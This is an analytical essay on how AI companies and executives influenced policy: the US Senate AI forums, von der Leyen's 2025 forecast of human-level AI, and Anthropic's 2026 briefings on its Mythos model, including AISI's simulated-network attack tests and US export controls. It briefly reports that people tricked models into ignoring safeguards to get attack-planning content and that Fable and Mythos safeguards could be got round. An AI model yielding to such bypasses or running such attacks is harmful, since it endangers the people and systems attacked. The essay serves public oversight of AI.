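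The roadmap's weakness on regulation does not prove that companies captured the process. Two Democrats and two Republicans had to agree on every line, and Young acknowledged that they had been vague where necessary to reach agreement. The roadmap also omitted the licensing regime that OpenAI and Microsoft had wanted.

### What became of the roadmap

According to Lawfare, Schumer told critics that he had meant the roadmap to inform committees, which he hoped would produce bipartisan bills that could pass by the end of 2024. The law firm Mintz's *Senate Leadership Releases Sweeping AI Policy Agenda* (2024) called a comprehensive law unlikely in that Congress, which ended in January 2025 without passing one or approving the $32 billion. One narrower idea became law in May 2025, when President Trump signed the Take It Down Act, which makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without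 their consent, including fakes made with AI. The senators had supported considering such a law, but the problem was already well known.

AI Now's directors called the forums a "stalling tactic" that had diverted the momentum for regulation into a closed process dominated by industry. Congress had at least one alternative, a licensing system that Hawley and Richard Blumenthal had proposed the day before the first forum. Schumer had great influence over which bills reached the Senate floor, but he had brought no AI bill there by the time he released the roadmap. Still, the forums could have stalled regulation only if Congress had been ready to act without them, and its record on regulating technology makes that doubtful.

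## The European Commission president's forecast of human-level reasoning, 2025

On 20 May 2025, Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, told a conference on the European Union's budget that officials had once expected AI to approach human reasoning only around 2050. "Now we expect this to happen already next year," she said.

The European Commission proposes the EU's laws and drafts its budget, so its president's expectations matter. The hosts of the Senate forums had attributed many views to unnamed participants, but the Commission eventually had to name its sources for the forecast: Dario Amodei, Sam Altman and Jensen Huang, who runs the chip company Nvidia. The president, Ursula von der Leyen, seems to have relied on what these executives said in public rather than on a private briefing.

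### From "some expect" to "we expect"

Von der Leyen had used almost the same words three months earlier, in her *Speech by President von der Leyen at the Artificial Intelligence Action Summit* (2025) in Paris. In between, the Commission published its AI Continent Action Plan, a strategy for making Europe a leader in AI.

| Date | Occasion | Wording |
|---|---|---|
| 11 February 2025 | Von der Leyen's speech in Paris | "Some expect models that will approach human reasoning within a year's time" |
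| April 2025 | AI Continent Action Plan | The next generation of models should bring a leap "towards Artificial General Intelligence" |
| 20 May 2025 | Von der Leyen's budget speech | "Now we expect this to happen already next year" |
| November 2025 | Commission spokesperson | The Commission is not predicting human-level AI next year |

In February, von der Leyen attributed the forecast to others without naming them. By May she had replaced "some" with "we", and her listeners could reasonably have assumed that the Commission had done its own analysis.

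In the *Speech by President von der Leyen at the Annual EU Budget Conference* (2025), the forecast was a small part of an argument for a more flexible budget. The EU had committed 90% of its budget in advance, and its flexible funds came to less than 4%. Von der Leyen thought this left too little room to respond to surprises such as new technology, floods and heatwaves. Immediately after the forecast, she said it was "simply impossible" to determine where innovation would lead by the end of the next budget.

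Her argument only required AI to be hard to predict. The next long-term budget would not start until 2028, so it made little difference whether AI approached human reasoning in 2026 or 2030. She mentioned AI only once more, in a list of industries that a new fund would support. If she had firmly expected machines to reason like people within 19 months, she would probably have said more about the consequences. The speech is therefore better evidence that executives influenced her words than that they changed her beliefs.

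The Action Plan is a more important document because the Commission meant to act on it. *Europe and the Geopolitics of AGI* (Negele, Juijn and colleagues, 2025) quotes the plan's description of AGI as "matching human capabilities". But *European Commission Announces Action Plan for an "AI Continent"* (Wójtowicz, 2025) traces the plan mainly to worries about European competitiveness, and finds hints of it in a July 2024 speech by von der Leyen. Her forecast in May also cannot have caused her plan to mobilise €200 billion for AI investment, which she had already announced at the Paris summit.

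### What the Commission disclosed

The Irish Council for Civil Liberties (ICCL), a campaign group, filed a freedom of information request asking what the May forecast was based on. According to *Ursula von der Leyen urged to retract AI comments on superintelligence* (Combs, 2025), the Commission eventually supplied its sources and quotes. Accounts of the disclosure name only Amodei, Huang and Altman.

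Combs does not reproduce the quotes, but describes them as marketing speeches by technology companies. The scientists who later criticised von der Leyen also called the executives' words "marketing statements". None of these accounts mentions a meeting, a call or a confidential demonstration, so the statements were almost certainly public.

Von der Leyen's staff could easily have found such forecasts without a briefing. Altman had told Bloomberg Businessweek that January that AGI would probably arrive during Donald Trump's term, much as he told Trump privately. In his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei wrote that "powerful AI" could come as early as 2026 but could also take much longer. His earliest date matches von der Leyen's, but if her staff took it from that essay, they left out his caveat.

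A rule requiring officials to publish notes of their meetings with executives would not have prevented this. However, the claim was much easier to trace than it would have been after a private conversation, because ICCL could ask for the sources and outsiders could compare them with the speech.

The disclosure is only the Commission's own account of its reasons, given months after the speech. An official answering the request might have looked for quotes that supported the sentence instead of finding out what the speechwriter had read. ICCL also complained to the European Ombudsman that a Commission response to a document request contained at least one link generated by ChatGPT. RTÉ's *ICCL files complaint against European Commission over use of ChatGPT* does not specify which request this was. The Commission replied that its staff used AI responsibly and that there was "always human oversight."

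### The scientists' letter

On 10 November 2025 ICCL published an open letter from 73 scientists in Europe, Britain and North America, according to MLex's *European Commission asked by 73 scientists to withdraw 'AI hype' statement* (2025). A week later the letter had more than 200 signatures, according to Shrishak and Birhane's *AI Hype Is Steering EU Policy Off Course* (2025). The signatories included Kris Shrishak, a fellow at ICCL, as well as computer scientists, psychologists and sociologists.

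They asked von der Leyen to retract the forecast, examine companies' claims more carefully and seek impartial scientific evidence. *AI a velká očekávání (4)* (2025) quotes their opening paragraphs, which call the forecast "unscientific and inaccurate". They thought the executives' claims were tied to their companies' finances, and that the Commission would lose its reputation as a reliable source of knowledge if it repeated those claims without checking them. They also feared the Commission was helping to inflate a financial bubble.

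The Commission did not retract the forecast. In RTÉ's *Scientists call on EU Commission President to withdraw AI comment*, a spokesperson said the Commission was not predicting human-level AI the next year, only observing that "progress is moving faster than older forecasts suggested." The spokesperson added that responsible planning meant preparing for different scenarios.

Von der Leyen did not say that, although it would have been sensible in May and fits the rest of the budget speech. She gave a date and said "we expect". Only the word "approach" supports the Commission, because AI could approach human reasoning without reaching it.

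### A biased source can be right

The scientists were right to be suspicious of the executives. Anthropic and OpenAI needed investors to fund their models, and Nvidia sold the chips that ran them. All three executives stood to gain if governments expected rapid progress, so their agreement was weak evidence for the forecast.

However, the executives' financial interest did not make the forecast wrong. Suppose an executive would predict human-level AI within a year whether or not it was coming. Listeners would then learn nothing from the prediction and should neither raise nor lower their estimate. To show that the forecast was wrong, the scientists needed evidence about AI as well as about the people selling it.

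According to CADE's *Scientists urge European Commission to retract "unscientific" AI claims*, the scientists maintained in their letter that no empirical data supported predictions of imminent human-level reasoning. That claim was too strong. A month after the letter, Negele and colleagues published a report describing models that had performed at gold-medal level in the International Mathematical Olympiad and ranked among the world's best competitive programmers. The same models made up facts, misunderstood simple physical situations and could not reliably run a small vending machine business. A reasonable person could have used this mixed evidence to argue for or against a short timeline.

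The scientists also complained that the executives had offered no "formal proof". Nobody can formally prove a forecast about technology, including one that human-level AI is decades away.

Independent experts also disagreed. Combs reports that Geoffrey Hinton, by then independent of Google, signed a petition in October 2025 to prohibit developing superintelligence, meaning AI that far surpasses human abilities. Campaigning to ban something that could not happen for generations would make little sense. What most researchers thought cannot be inferred from two hundred signatures on one letter, because people who disagreed with it had no reason to sign.

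The scientists' complaint about the Commission's methods was much stronger. Von der Leyen presented a prediction by interested parties as the Commission's own, and the Commission does not seem to have cited any independent source when ICCL asked for one. That would have been poor practice even if the forecast had come true.

Shrishak and Birhane argue that such speculation also costs taxpayers money. They cite the Commission's in-house chatbot, which should cost about €7 million over three years, and EU plans to triple data centre capacity within five to seven years, when data centres already used 22% of Ireland's electricity in 2024. But officials could have supported these projects without expecting human-level AI. A chatbot that drafts letters may be worth €7 million even if it never reasons like a person, and Europe might want more data centres because its companies use more AI.

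The two critics describe a similar case in Germany. Karsten Wildberger, the federal minister for digitalisation, said that machines were surpassing human intelligence "for the first time" and endorsed Huang in the same speech. Huang was an odd choice of authority because he heads an American chip company and the speech was about making Europe less dependent on foreign technology.

### Independent forecasts available in May 2025

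The Commission had better sources than the executives, including the first full *International AI Safety Report*, which a large group of scientists led by Yoshua Bengio published in January 2025. It drew on experts nominated by 30 countries and several international bodies, including the EU. The report did not give a year for human-level AI, and described disagreement among experts about whether progress would be slow or extremely fast. That disagreement would have supported von der Leyen's argument for a flexible budget better than the executives' claims did.

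Von der Leyen could also have cited *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024), a survey in which 2,778 researchers estimated when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. Their combined answers gave a 10% chance by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047. The second date is close to the "around 2050" that she treated as out of date.

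The survey does not fully contradict her, because a machine could approach human reasoning long before it outperformed people at everything. It also supported the Commission's later defence. In a similar survey a year earlier, researchers had put the 50% date at 2060, 13 years later than in this one. Von der Leyen could still have got her audience's attention by saying that researchers saw about a 10% chance of extremely capable AI by 2027 and that their expected dates were getting closer.

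Some of the surveyed researchers worked for AI companies, and experts had often misjudged the pace of AI. But nobody had selected the survey's answers to attract investment, and anyone could read the exact question.

A third approach was to measure existing models. In March 2025 METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, published *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*. Its researchers timed skilled people on various tasks, mostly in software, then found the task length at which a model succeeded half the time. For the best model this was a little under an hour, and the figure had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

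The 21 months from March 2025 to December 2026 allow three doublings, which would lengthen a one-hour task to eight hours. An official could therefore have predicted that by the end of 2026, models would complete about half of the software tasks that take a person a full working day. That prediction is much narrower than von der Leyen's, but anyone could check it. It was also roughly right, since leading models now often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more.

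Negele and colleagues published their own assessment in December 2025, too late to inform the speech. They defined AGI as AI that matches or exceeds people at most economically useful cognitive work, and thought it could plausibly emerge between 2030 and 2040, or possibly earlier. They worked at research institutes and universities and did not sell AI models. They considered "next year" too soon to be the main forecast, but thought Europe should prepare for AGI and that its governments knew too little about how fast AI was advancing.

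### What AI could do by the end of 2026

The forecast was for 2026, which is almost over, and it looks much better now than when the scientists wrote their letter. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He found it with the company's AI, Claude, as Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026). The proof is written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

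Models have also improved on *Humanity's Last Exam*, a broader test of difficult questions from many academic subjects. The best model scored 8% when Phan and colleagues published it in early 2025, and later models have scored far higher.

If "human reasoning" means solving hard problems that have definite answers, AI has done more than approach it.

The answer is less clear if the phrase includes recognising the limits of one's own knowledge. Even the best models still sometimes make up facts when they lack the information to answer, where a careful person would more often admit to not knowing.

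The forecast is harder to judge under a stricter definition, such as matching people at most economically useful cognitive work. In late 2025, Negele and colleagues found that models consistently did worse at tasks that need tacit knowledge or long-term planning, although AI has advanced a great deal since then. In an essay discussed in Transformer's *Dario Amodei's warnings don't add up*, published after September 2025, Amodei estimated that powerful AI was one or two years away.

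Von der Leyen never defined "human reasoning", so both she and her critics can claim that events proved them right. The executives gave her a better idea of how quickly AI would advance than the old expectation of 2050 did. But the Commission had no good way to know that in May 2025, and could just as easily have repeated one of OpenAI's 2017 predictions, such as that robotics would be "completely solved" within three years.

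### Von der Leyen's own contacts with executives

Von der Leyen met Altman in Brussels at the start of June 2023, almost two years before the budget speech. There is no public evidence that he gave her the forecast then. That September, she quoted to the European Parliament the public statement signed by Altman, Amodei and Hassabis, which warned that AI might cause human extinction.

There may have been other contacts that left no record. The European Ombudsman's *Recommendation on how the European Commission dealt with a request* describes a text message about trade that the French president sent to von der Leyen in January 2024. The Commission could not find the message because it had arrived through Signal with disappearing messages switched on. The lack of any record that Amodei or Huang spoke to her before the budget speech is therefore only weak evidence that they did not.

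The clearest case of private access came after the forecast. G7 leaders were due to have a working lunch with Amodei and the heads of other leading AI companies on 17 June 2026, according to Euronews (2026). A photograph published with Nolan (2026), *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, shows Altman and Demis Hassabis at the G7 summit in Evian, France.

The US government had just forced Anthropic to cut off foreign users of its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. According to Hürriyet Daily News' *EU chief says Europe, US need to be strong partners in AI*, von der Leyen told the leaders and executives that the United States and the EU "need to be strong partners in AI", and that both sides would benefit if their citizens and companies could safely use the best models. She was there to ask for access as well as to listen. Published reports do not reveal what the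 executives told her.

In Paris in 2025, von der Leyen called on Europe to "accelerate", but in her State of the Union speech on 16 September 2026 she called for pacing the development of frontier AI models. She said the EU would bring AI laboratories together to discuss how public authorities could help them do this, according to Stanciuc's *Ursula Von der Leyen backs AI slowdown in State of the Union* (2026). She also promised closer cooperation on safety with Canada, Britain and other like-minded countries, according to Euronews' *Von der Leyen calls for pacing frontier AI models* (2026).

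The executives may have encouraged this change over lunch, but she could also have got the idea from their employees. In late July, more than 1,200 workers at Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta had publicly asked the US government to help plan a slowdown.

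## Anthropic's briefings on its Mythos model, spring 2026

In spring 2026, Anthropic told senior US officials that its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, could find unknown flaws in software and work out how to exploit them. It gave some of these briefings before announcing the model on 7 April. By mid-June, the Treasury had warned the largest American banks about Mythos, President Trump had signed an order on early access to powerful AI, and the Commerce Department had barred foreigners from using two newer Anthropic models.

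Unlike the forecasts that von der Leyen repeated in 2025, which were about AI that did not yet exist, Anthropic's claim was about a model it already had, so anyone it gave access to could test the claim.

| Date in 2026 | Who gave the warning | Who heard it |
|---|---|---|
| Before 7 April | Anthropic | Senior US officials |
| 7 April | The Treasury secretary and the chair of the Federal Reserve | Heads of large banks |
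| 17 April | Dario Amodei | The White House chief of staff and the Treasury secretary |
| 23 April | Anthropic and OpenAI, separately | Staff of the House Homeland Security Committee |
| 7 and 8 May | Anthropic | Technology chiefs of federal agencies |
| 13 May | Anthropic | The House Homeland Security Committee |
| 11 June | Amazon's chief executive | The Treasury secretary |

### Officials' earlier distrust of Anthropic

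Leading figures in the administration had publicly dismissed warnings like Anthropic's. In February 2025 Vice President JD Vance told the Paris AI summit that the future of AI would not be won by "hand-wringing about safety" (Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment*). That October David Sacks, a venture capitalist who then led White House policy on AI, accused Anthropic of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Axios' *New AI battle* (2025)).

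Relations between Anthropic and the Trump administration got worse in early 2026. Anthropic wanted an assurance that the Pentagon would not use its models for fully autonomous weapons or surveillance of Americans, but the Pentagon insisted on being able to use them for any lawful purpose. In February, Trump told all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and the Pentagon labelled the company a supply chain risk. Boak and O'Brien (2026) report in *White House chief of staff to meet with Anthropic CEO* that a judge blocked Trump's directive in March.

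Anthropic therefore needed friends in Washington that spring, and officials had an obvious reason to be suspicious if it offered them something alarming.

### Warnings before the launch

News of the model first got out by accident in late March, when a draft blog post leaked in which Anthropic warned of AI that could exploit software flaws faster than defenders could respond. Anthropic told the technology newsletter Platformer that it had briefed senior officials before the launch on what the model could do in attack and defence (*Why Anthropic's new model has cybersecurity experts rattled*). The officials included staff at the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the US civilian cyber agency, and at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests models for the Commerce Department. A company spokesperson said that bringing the government in early had been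 "a priority from the start", according to heise online's *US government met with AI manufacturers before Mythos preview rollout*.

Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent also held a call with Amodei, Sam Altman and the heads of Google, Microsoft and two security companies. CNBC reported that the call took place a week before the launch and that the officials asked about the security of AI models and how to respond to cyberattacks (Varghese, 2026, *Vance, Bessent questioned tech giants on AI security before Anthropic's Mythos release*).

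In May the Wall Street Journal described an April call with nearly the same guests, in an article that Sarkariforms reposted as *How Anthropic's Mythos threw the White House AI strategy into chaos*. Vance told the executives that models like Mythos could disrupt small-town banks, hospitals and water plants, and that local governments were not equipped to cope. "We all need to work together on this," he said. The Journal reported that a White House briefing had helped to alarm him, but did not say who gave it. The briefers may have been Anthropic staff, or government officials who had already heard from the company.

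Reports of JD Vance's call with tech CEOs may describe two calls, or one call that was misdated. TheWrap's *JD Vance Holds AI Wake-Up Call With Tech CEOs* places the call in the same week as a report that unauthorised users had got into Mythos, which suggests a date after the launch. The date matters because Vance was probably reacting to private information if he spoke before the launch, but could have read most of it in a newspaper if he spoke afterwards.

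Vance's examples do not settle the matter. *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic's announcement of the model, mentioned attacks on hospitals and schools, but not small-town banks or water plants. Platformer noted launch-day news of Iran hacking American water and energy utilities, which would have given Vance a separate reason to worry about water.

### The bank meeting

On 7 April, the day of the announcement, Bessent and Jerome Powell, then chair of the Federal Reserve, called the heads of the largest American banks to the Treasury. The chief executives of Citigroup, Morgan Stanley, Bank of America, Wells Fargo and Goldman Sachs attended, according to Bloomberg's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic's New AI* (2026). Bessent and Powell wanted to make sure the banks knew about the risks from Mythos and similar models and were protecting their systems. heise online reported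 that the government also asked banks with access to Mythos to use it to search for flaws.

This meeting is the best evidence that the private briefings affected what officials did. Bessent and Powell arranged it at short notice, but they are very unlikely to have done so in the few hours after a public announcement, so they must have known something beforehand, from Anthropic or at least from the leak.

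Without the briefings, a similar meeting would probably still have happened a few days later. The Bank of Canada met with Canada's major banks about Mythos on 10 April, and the Bank of England was planning its own meeting.

On the same day, Kevin Hassett, director of the White House's National Economic Council, told Fox News that Anthropic had agreed to hold back the model "until our officials have figured everything out." This made the company's own decision sound like a concession to the government. Anthropic had given a different reason in its announcement, saying that it did not plan to release Mythos Preview generally and wanted to develop better safeguards before releasing other models as capable.

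### Amodei at the White House

On 17 April Amodei met Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, and Bessent joined them. A Trump adviser told Axios that Wiles's job was "to hear Dario out", work out which parts of what he said were nonsense and find a way forward (*Bessent and Wiles met Anthropic's Amodei in sign of thaw*). Both sides agreed to leave the Pentagon dispute out of the discussion. Afterwards the White House called the meeting "productive and constructive".

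Within two weeks, White House staff were drafting guidance that would let agencies use Mythos despite the Pentagon's label, according to Axios' *White House workshops plan to bring back Anthropic* (2026). Wiles had been receptive to Treasury Secretary Bessent's concerns about what Mythos could do to the financial sector, which helped to reopen contact with Anthropic (Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center*). She could more easily accept a warning about banks from him than one from a company the president had tried to ban.

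Axios' *Trump officials negotiating access to Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* (2026) quotes one official who accused Anthropic of "fear tactics" and of using Mythos "to find friendly ears in the government." The official added, "They're succeeding." Agencies that took Anthropic's warning more seriously wanted its product more. Another official explained that the Department of Energy, for example, did not care about the Pentagon's quarrel with Anthropic because it was worried about China attacking the power grid and wanted the company's help.

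Officials believed Anthropic's warning enough to stop the company from taking on new users. The White House opposed its plan to expand access from about 50 organisations to 120, citing security and a possible shortage of computing power for government users. Anthropic replied that "compute is not a constraint" (Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026)).

### Two briefings for Congress

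Anthropic and OpenAI gave separate classified briefings to staff of the House Homeland Security Committee on 23 April. According to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic meet with House committee over advanced cyber models*, the briefings covered new models, the security of critical infrastructure and a White House memo accusing China of copying American AI on an industrial scale. The committee's chair, Andrew Garbarino, said such meetings helped ensure that "Congress is asking the right questions."

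Some members sounded much more alarmed that month, but they were reacting to a session separate from Anthropic's briefing, on AI models that people had tricked into ignoring their safeguards. That session included ways to plan a school shooting or a bombing. August Pfluger, a Texas Republican, called what he had seen "very scary", and Andy Ogles, a Tennessee Republican, called it "rather frightening".

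On 13 May two Anthropic employees, Logan Graham and Josh Tilstra, gave the committee a closed briefing with a live demonstration of Mythos. A committee aide said that members saw how AI could find and reason through software flaws, and that this "reinforced the urgency" of giving federal agencies access to the best American models (CyberScoop's *Closed briefing sets stage for House hearing on Anthropic's Mythos*). Another person at the briefing said members of both parties had asked about America's lead in computing power, whether the government was using Mythos, and how the supply chain label was affecting its access.

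These were reasonable questions, but they also suited Anthropic, which wanted the label removed. CyberScoop's sources did not mention anyone asking how often Mythos failed or who had chosen the demonstration task. The aide's word "reinforced" suggests that some members already agreed, as Hall and Deardorff's account of lobbying would predict.

The committee's senior Democrat, Bennie Thompson, and the leaders of its cybersecurity subcommittee, Ogles and Delia Ramirez, could not attend the demonstration. Ogles said he planned a hearing, and the committee's Democrats asked for a classified briefing.

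### What Anthropic offered as proof

Anthropic announced that Mythos had found thousands of serious software flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had gone unnoticed for 27 years in an operating system known for its security. Outsiders could check that example because the system's maintainers had already fixed it.

They could not check most of the others, because publishing an unfixed flaw would help attackers. For many of these, Anthropic published a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from its description of the flaw. Anyone who later receives the description can recompute the code and confirm that the text is unchanged. The hashes could prove that Anthropic had written the descriptions by 7 April, but not that the flaws were real or serious.

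Anthropic also withheld its best model from most customers, which probably lost it sales and so made its claim more credible than words alone would have. But the restricted release brought enormous publicity, and Anthropic planned to charge the selected organisations once they had used up their free credits.

### The doubters

Sacks, by then a part-time adviser to the president, said on his podcast in April that when Anthropic frightened people, listeners had to ask, "Is this a tactic? Is this part of their Chicken Little routine?" He decided that this time the warning was "more on the real side", for a reason that didn't depend on trusting Anthropic. Models that write better code, he argued, should also be better at finding flaws in code and combining them into an attack.

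This was a real but limited change for Sacks, who had accused Anthropic of fear-mongering six months earlier. He later complained that people were treating Mythos like an existential threat, and said it was not one as long as they used the tools to improve their security.

Heidy Khlaaf, who used to work on safety at OpenAI and is now chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, objected that Anthropic had not compared Mythos with existing automated security tools or published its rate of false positives (reported flaws that do not exist). A tool that reports a thousand flaws is of little use if 900 are imaginary and experts must check them all. She also thought the restricted release protected Anthropic's "safety first" image while making it harder for outsiders to test its claims.

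Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos isn't a sentient super-hacker, it's a sales pitch* pointed out that the claim of thousands of severe flaws relied on just 198 manual reviews. That many could be enough if the reports were chosen at random. If reviewers had confirmed 90% of them, for example, the true rate would probably be within about four percentage points of that. But the confirmed rate would be misleading if Anthropic had sent reviewers its most promising finds.

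On 22 May, Anthropic reported in *Project Glasswing: An initial update* (2026) that it and about 50 partners had found more than ten thousand serious flaws. Six outside security firms had by then assessed 1,752 flaws in open-source software that Mythos had classed as serious. They found that 91% were real but only 62% were serious. These results answered Khlaaf's question fairly well, but Anthropic published them more than six weeks after Bessent and Powell had warned the banks.

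In April, Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, wrote "Mythos drama = BS from self-delusion," according to Telecomlive's *Meta's most-popular former employee and father of AI Yann LeCun*. He was replying to the security company Aisle, which said that smaller, cheaper models could reproduce much of the analysis Anthropic had showcased. LeCun was accusing Anthropic of fooling itself, whereas the official who complained of "fear tactics" thought the company was manipulating the government.

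*Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), by the research institute Epoch AI, gives the doubters some support. Epoch AI distinguished between finding flaws and exploiting them, and thought earlier models were already very good at finding flaws. The maintainers of curl, a widely used software tool, had already checked it with other AI tools when Mythos found one minor flaw and reported four false positives. The lead maintainer saw no evidence that Mythos was better than those other tools.

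The number of serious flaws recorded at 21 large organisations was 142% above the 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. Epoch AI warned that the increase might reflect how much more companies were spending to look for flaws, since Anthropic had offered its partners up to $100 million in credits.

Aisle's objection was mainly about Mythos's ability to find flaws. It largely did not address Anthropic's claim about exploiting them, which is the more dangerous ability. Epoch AI combined about 15 tests, most of which measured exploitation, and estimated that Mythos was seven months ahead of the previous trend, with a plausible range of three to 13 months. It concluded that the model's abilities were not just hype.

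The security expert Bruce Schneier still thought Anthropic had disclosed too little. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, he complained that journalists had repeated the company's claims uncritically and that Anthropic was asking the public to trust it. Anthropic's partners could have told officials more, but its confidentiality rules at first limited what they could share. Anthropic later let them pass findings to other companies, regulators and the public, according to Tech Brew's *Mythos was built behind closed doors. Now everyone's on notice*.

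### AISI's test

AISI, the British government's testing body, published an independent check, *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, within about a week of the launch. Its researchers first gave Mythos puzzles in which a model must break into a system to retrieve hidden text. Mythos solved 73% of the expert-level puzzles. No model could solve puzzles at that level before April 2025.

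Each puzzle tests only a few skills, but a real attack involves many steps in sequence, so AISI also built a simulated company network called The Last Ones. A full attack on it takes 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking it over completely. The researchers estimated that a person would need 20 hours to finish. Mythos finished in three of ten attempts and completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16 steps and never finished.

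With only ten attempts, three successes are consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%.

AISI acknowledged the limits of its test. The researchers told Mythos to attack and gave it access to the network. Nobody was defending the simulated company, some common security tools were missing, and there was no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI concluded that Mythos could attack small, weakly defended systems once inside, but AISI could not say whether it would succeed against well-defended ones. Mythos also failed to complete an attack on a second simulated network, Cooling Tower, which imitates industrial equipment, although it got stuck on the network's ordinary computers rather than the equipment.

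On 15 April the British government sent businesses an open letter that cited AISI's test of Mythos and urged them to improve their basic security. In The Record's *UK warns businesses to address cyber risks amid Anthropic AI panic*, Ciaran Martin, an Oxford professor, said AISI had brought "much needed rigorous realism to the frenzy". He compared Mythos to a football striker who scores brilliantly against teams with no goalkeeper but has yet to face a great one.

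In May AISI tested a newer version, which completed The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and Cooling Tower in three of ten (Shah, 2026, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*). The extra successes on the first network could be due to chance, but solving the second was a clear advance. Epoch AI identifies this as the version that Anthropic's partners had been using since 7 April. If so, AISI's first test understated the capabilities of the model those partners were using.

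Officials could also have learned of the trend without a company briefing. In November 2025 AISI estimated that AI's cyber abilities were doubling every eight months, and by February it had shortened the doubling time to 4.7 months, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*. Abilities would nearly triple in a year at the first rate and grow almost sixfold at the second. Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then went well beyond the faster trend.

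### CISA without the model

In the United States, CAISI was reportedly testing Mythos in April and the National Security Agency was using it. Axios' *CISA lacks access to Anthropic's Mythos* reported that Anthropic had briefed CISA, whose job includes helping to protect banks and power plants, but that the agency was not among the 40 or more organisations with access. Its staff therefore could not check for themselves what they had been told Mythos could do.

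It is unclear why CISA went without. The administration had been shrinking the agency, which had lost more than a third of its workforce, and Trump had proposed cutting its budget by up to $707 million. Because the government had already let this expertise go, Anthropic cannot have displaced it.

CISA got full access to Mythos in June, about two months after the launch, according to Defense One's *CISA now has full Mythos Preview access, people familiar say*. The White House's national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, had still not told the agency how to use the model. Technology chiefs at other agencies had privately complained that his office was not briefing them adequately either. Anthropic had briefed them itself on 7 and 8 May, in sessions on defending their systems against models like Mythos (Washington Technology's *Anthropic held cyberthreat briefings with agency CIOs last month*).

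### From talk of licensing to a voluntary order

In early May the New York Times reported that the administration was discussing a formal government review of new models before release. Joe Biden had ordered companies to test their models and share the results with the government, and Trump had revoked that order on the first day of his second term. Hassett compared the likely process to the approval of new medicines. Google, Microsoft and Elon Musk's xAI agreed to give CAISI early access to their models.

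Members of Congress were also citing Mythos. On 13 May Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, wrote to Bessent and four other officials that Mythos had made it more urgent to understand the security risks of advanced AI (Office of Senator Jim Banks, 2026).

Trump was due to sign an executive order on AI and cybersecurity on 21 May, with the heads of leading technology companies watching, but he called off the signing at the last minute. According to CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order*, he and his senior advisers had concerns about the order, and technology executives opposed it. On 2 June he signed a milder version, under which developers may choose to give the government access to a powerful model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. A leaked draft had proposed 90 days. The order also requires the Treasury to set up a clearinghouse with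 industry to coordinate finding and fixing software flaws.

CSIS thought Mythos had changed the administration's approach very little, since the order was voluntary and most major developers already had testing agreements with CAISI. The Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) called it a significant shift. The order required nothing of companies, which supports CSIS's view. But the administration had scrapped Biden's order on its first day and was now once again asking to see models before their release, and Mythos is the most obvious reason.

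It is harder to tell how much of this Anthropic achieved in private. Mythos would have alarmed officials without any briefings, once its partners and AISI reported what it could do. OpenAI was also previewing a model with similar abilities by early May. In April Jack Clark, Anthropic's policy chief, had said that Mythos was not a "special model" and had predicted, nearly correctly, that rivals would match it within months. The briefings let officials act sooner and let Anthropic join the discussion of what to do.

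The risk to banks made the warning more persuasive in Washington. An attack on them could threaten the whole financial system, which Bessent was already responsible for protecting. But there is no sign that the banks raised the alarm first, since he and Powell had to call them in.

Public opinion probably mattered less. Most Americans wanted the federal government to regulate AI, and opposition to data centres was growing before the midterm elections. That might explain why Trump wanted to sign something, but not why he chose cybersecurity or why he then signed a weaker order than voters presumably wanted.

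Other technology companies are the most likely reason the order was milder. Anthropic had helped persuade the government that powerful models were dangerous, but executives at other companies helped persuade it to do little about them. Critics who say the industry captured this policy would have to explain why the industry was divided.

### Amazon's warning and the export controls

On 9 June Anthropic released Mythos 5, for approved users, and Fable 5, a public version whose safeguards passed risky questions to a weaker model. Two days later Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, called Bessent to say that people could get round these models' safeguards, according to Axios' *They screwed us* (2026). On the evening of 12 June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from using either model (Just Security's *The Mythos Recall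 and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook*). Anthropic shut both models down for everyone.

Officials and Anthropic disagree about what happened in between. Officials told Axios that Anthropic had known about the weakness, released the models anyway and at first refused to treat it as a real problem. Anthropic said the government had explicitly approved Fable's release, and a person close to the company denied that it had refused to fix anything. Relations were already tense. A few weeks earlier, the White House had threatened export controls because Anthropic had given Mythos to a foreign telecoms company with alleged links to the Chinese Communist Party.

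In April Anthropic described the danger. By June it was selling a product to the public and telling officials that the danger was under control. Officials believed Amazon's warning instead. Amazon was one of Anthropic's first partners on Mythos and offered the model through its cloud service, so it had some interest in keeping Anthropic's models available. This made its warning more credible than the same warning from a rival.

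Anthropic had also weakened its own case. On 2 June it wrote in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that general release of Mythos-level cyber skills would need very strong safeguards, and that neither it nor, as far as it knew, any other developer had built them yet. It released Fable 5 a week later, which gave officials who remembered the earlier statement good reason to ask what had changed.

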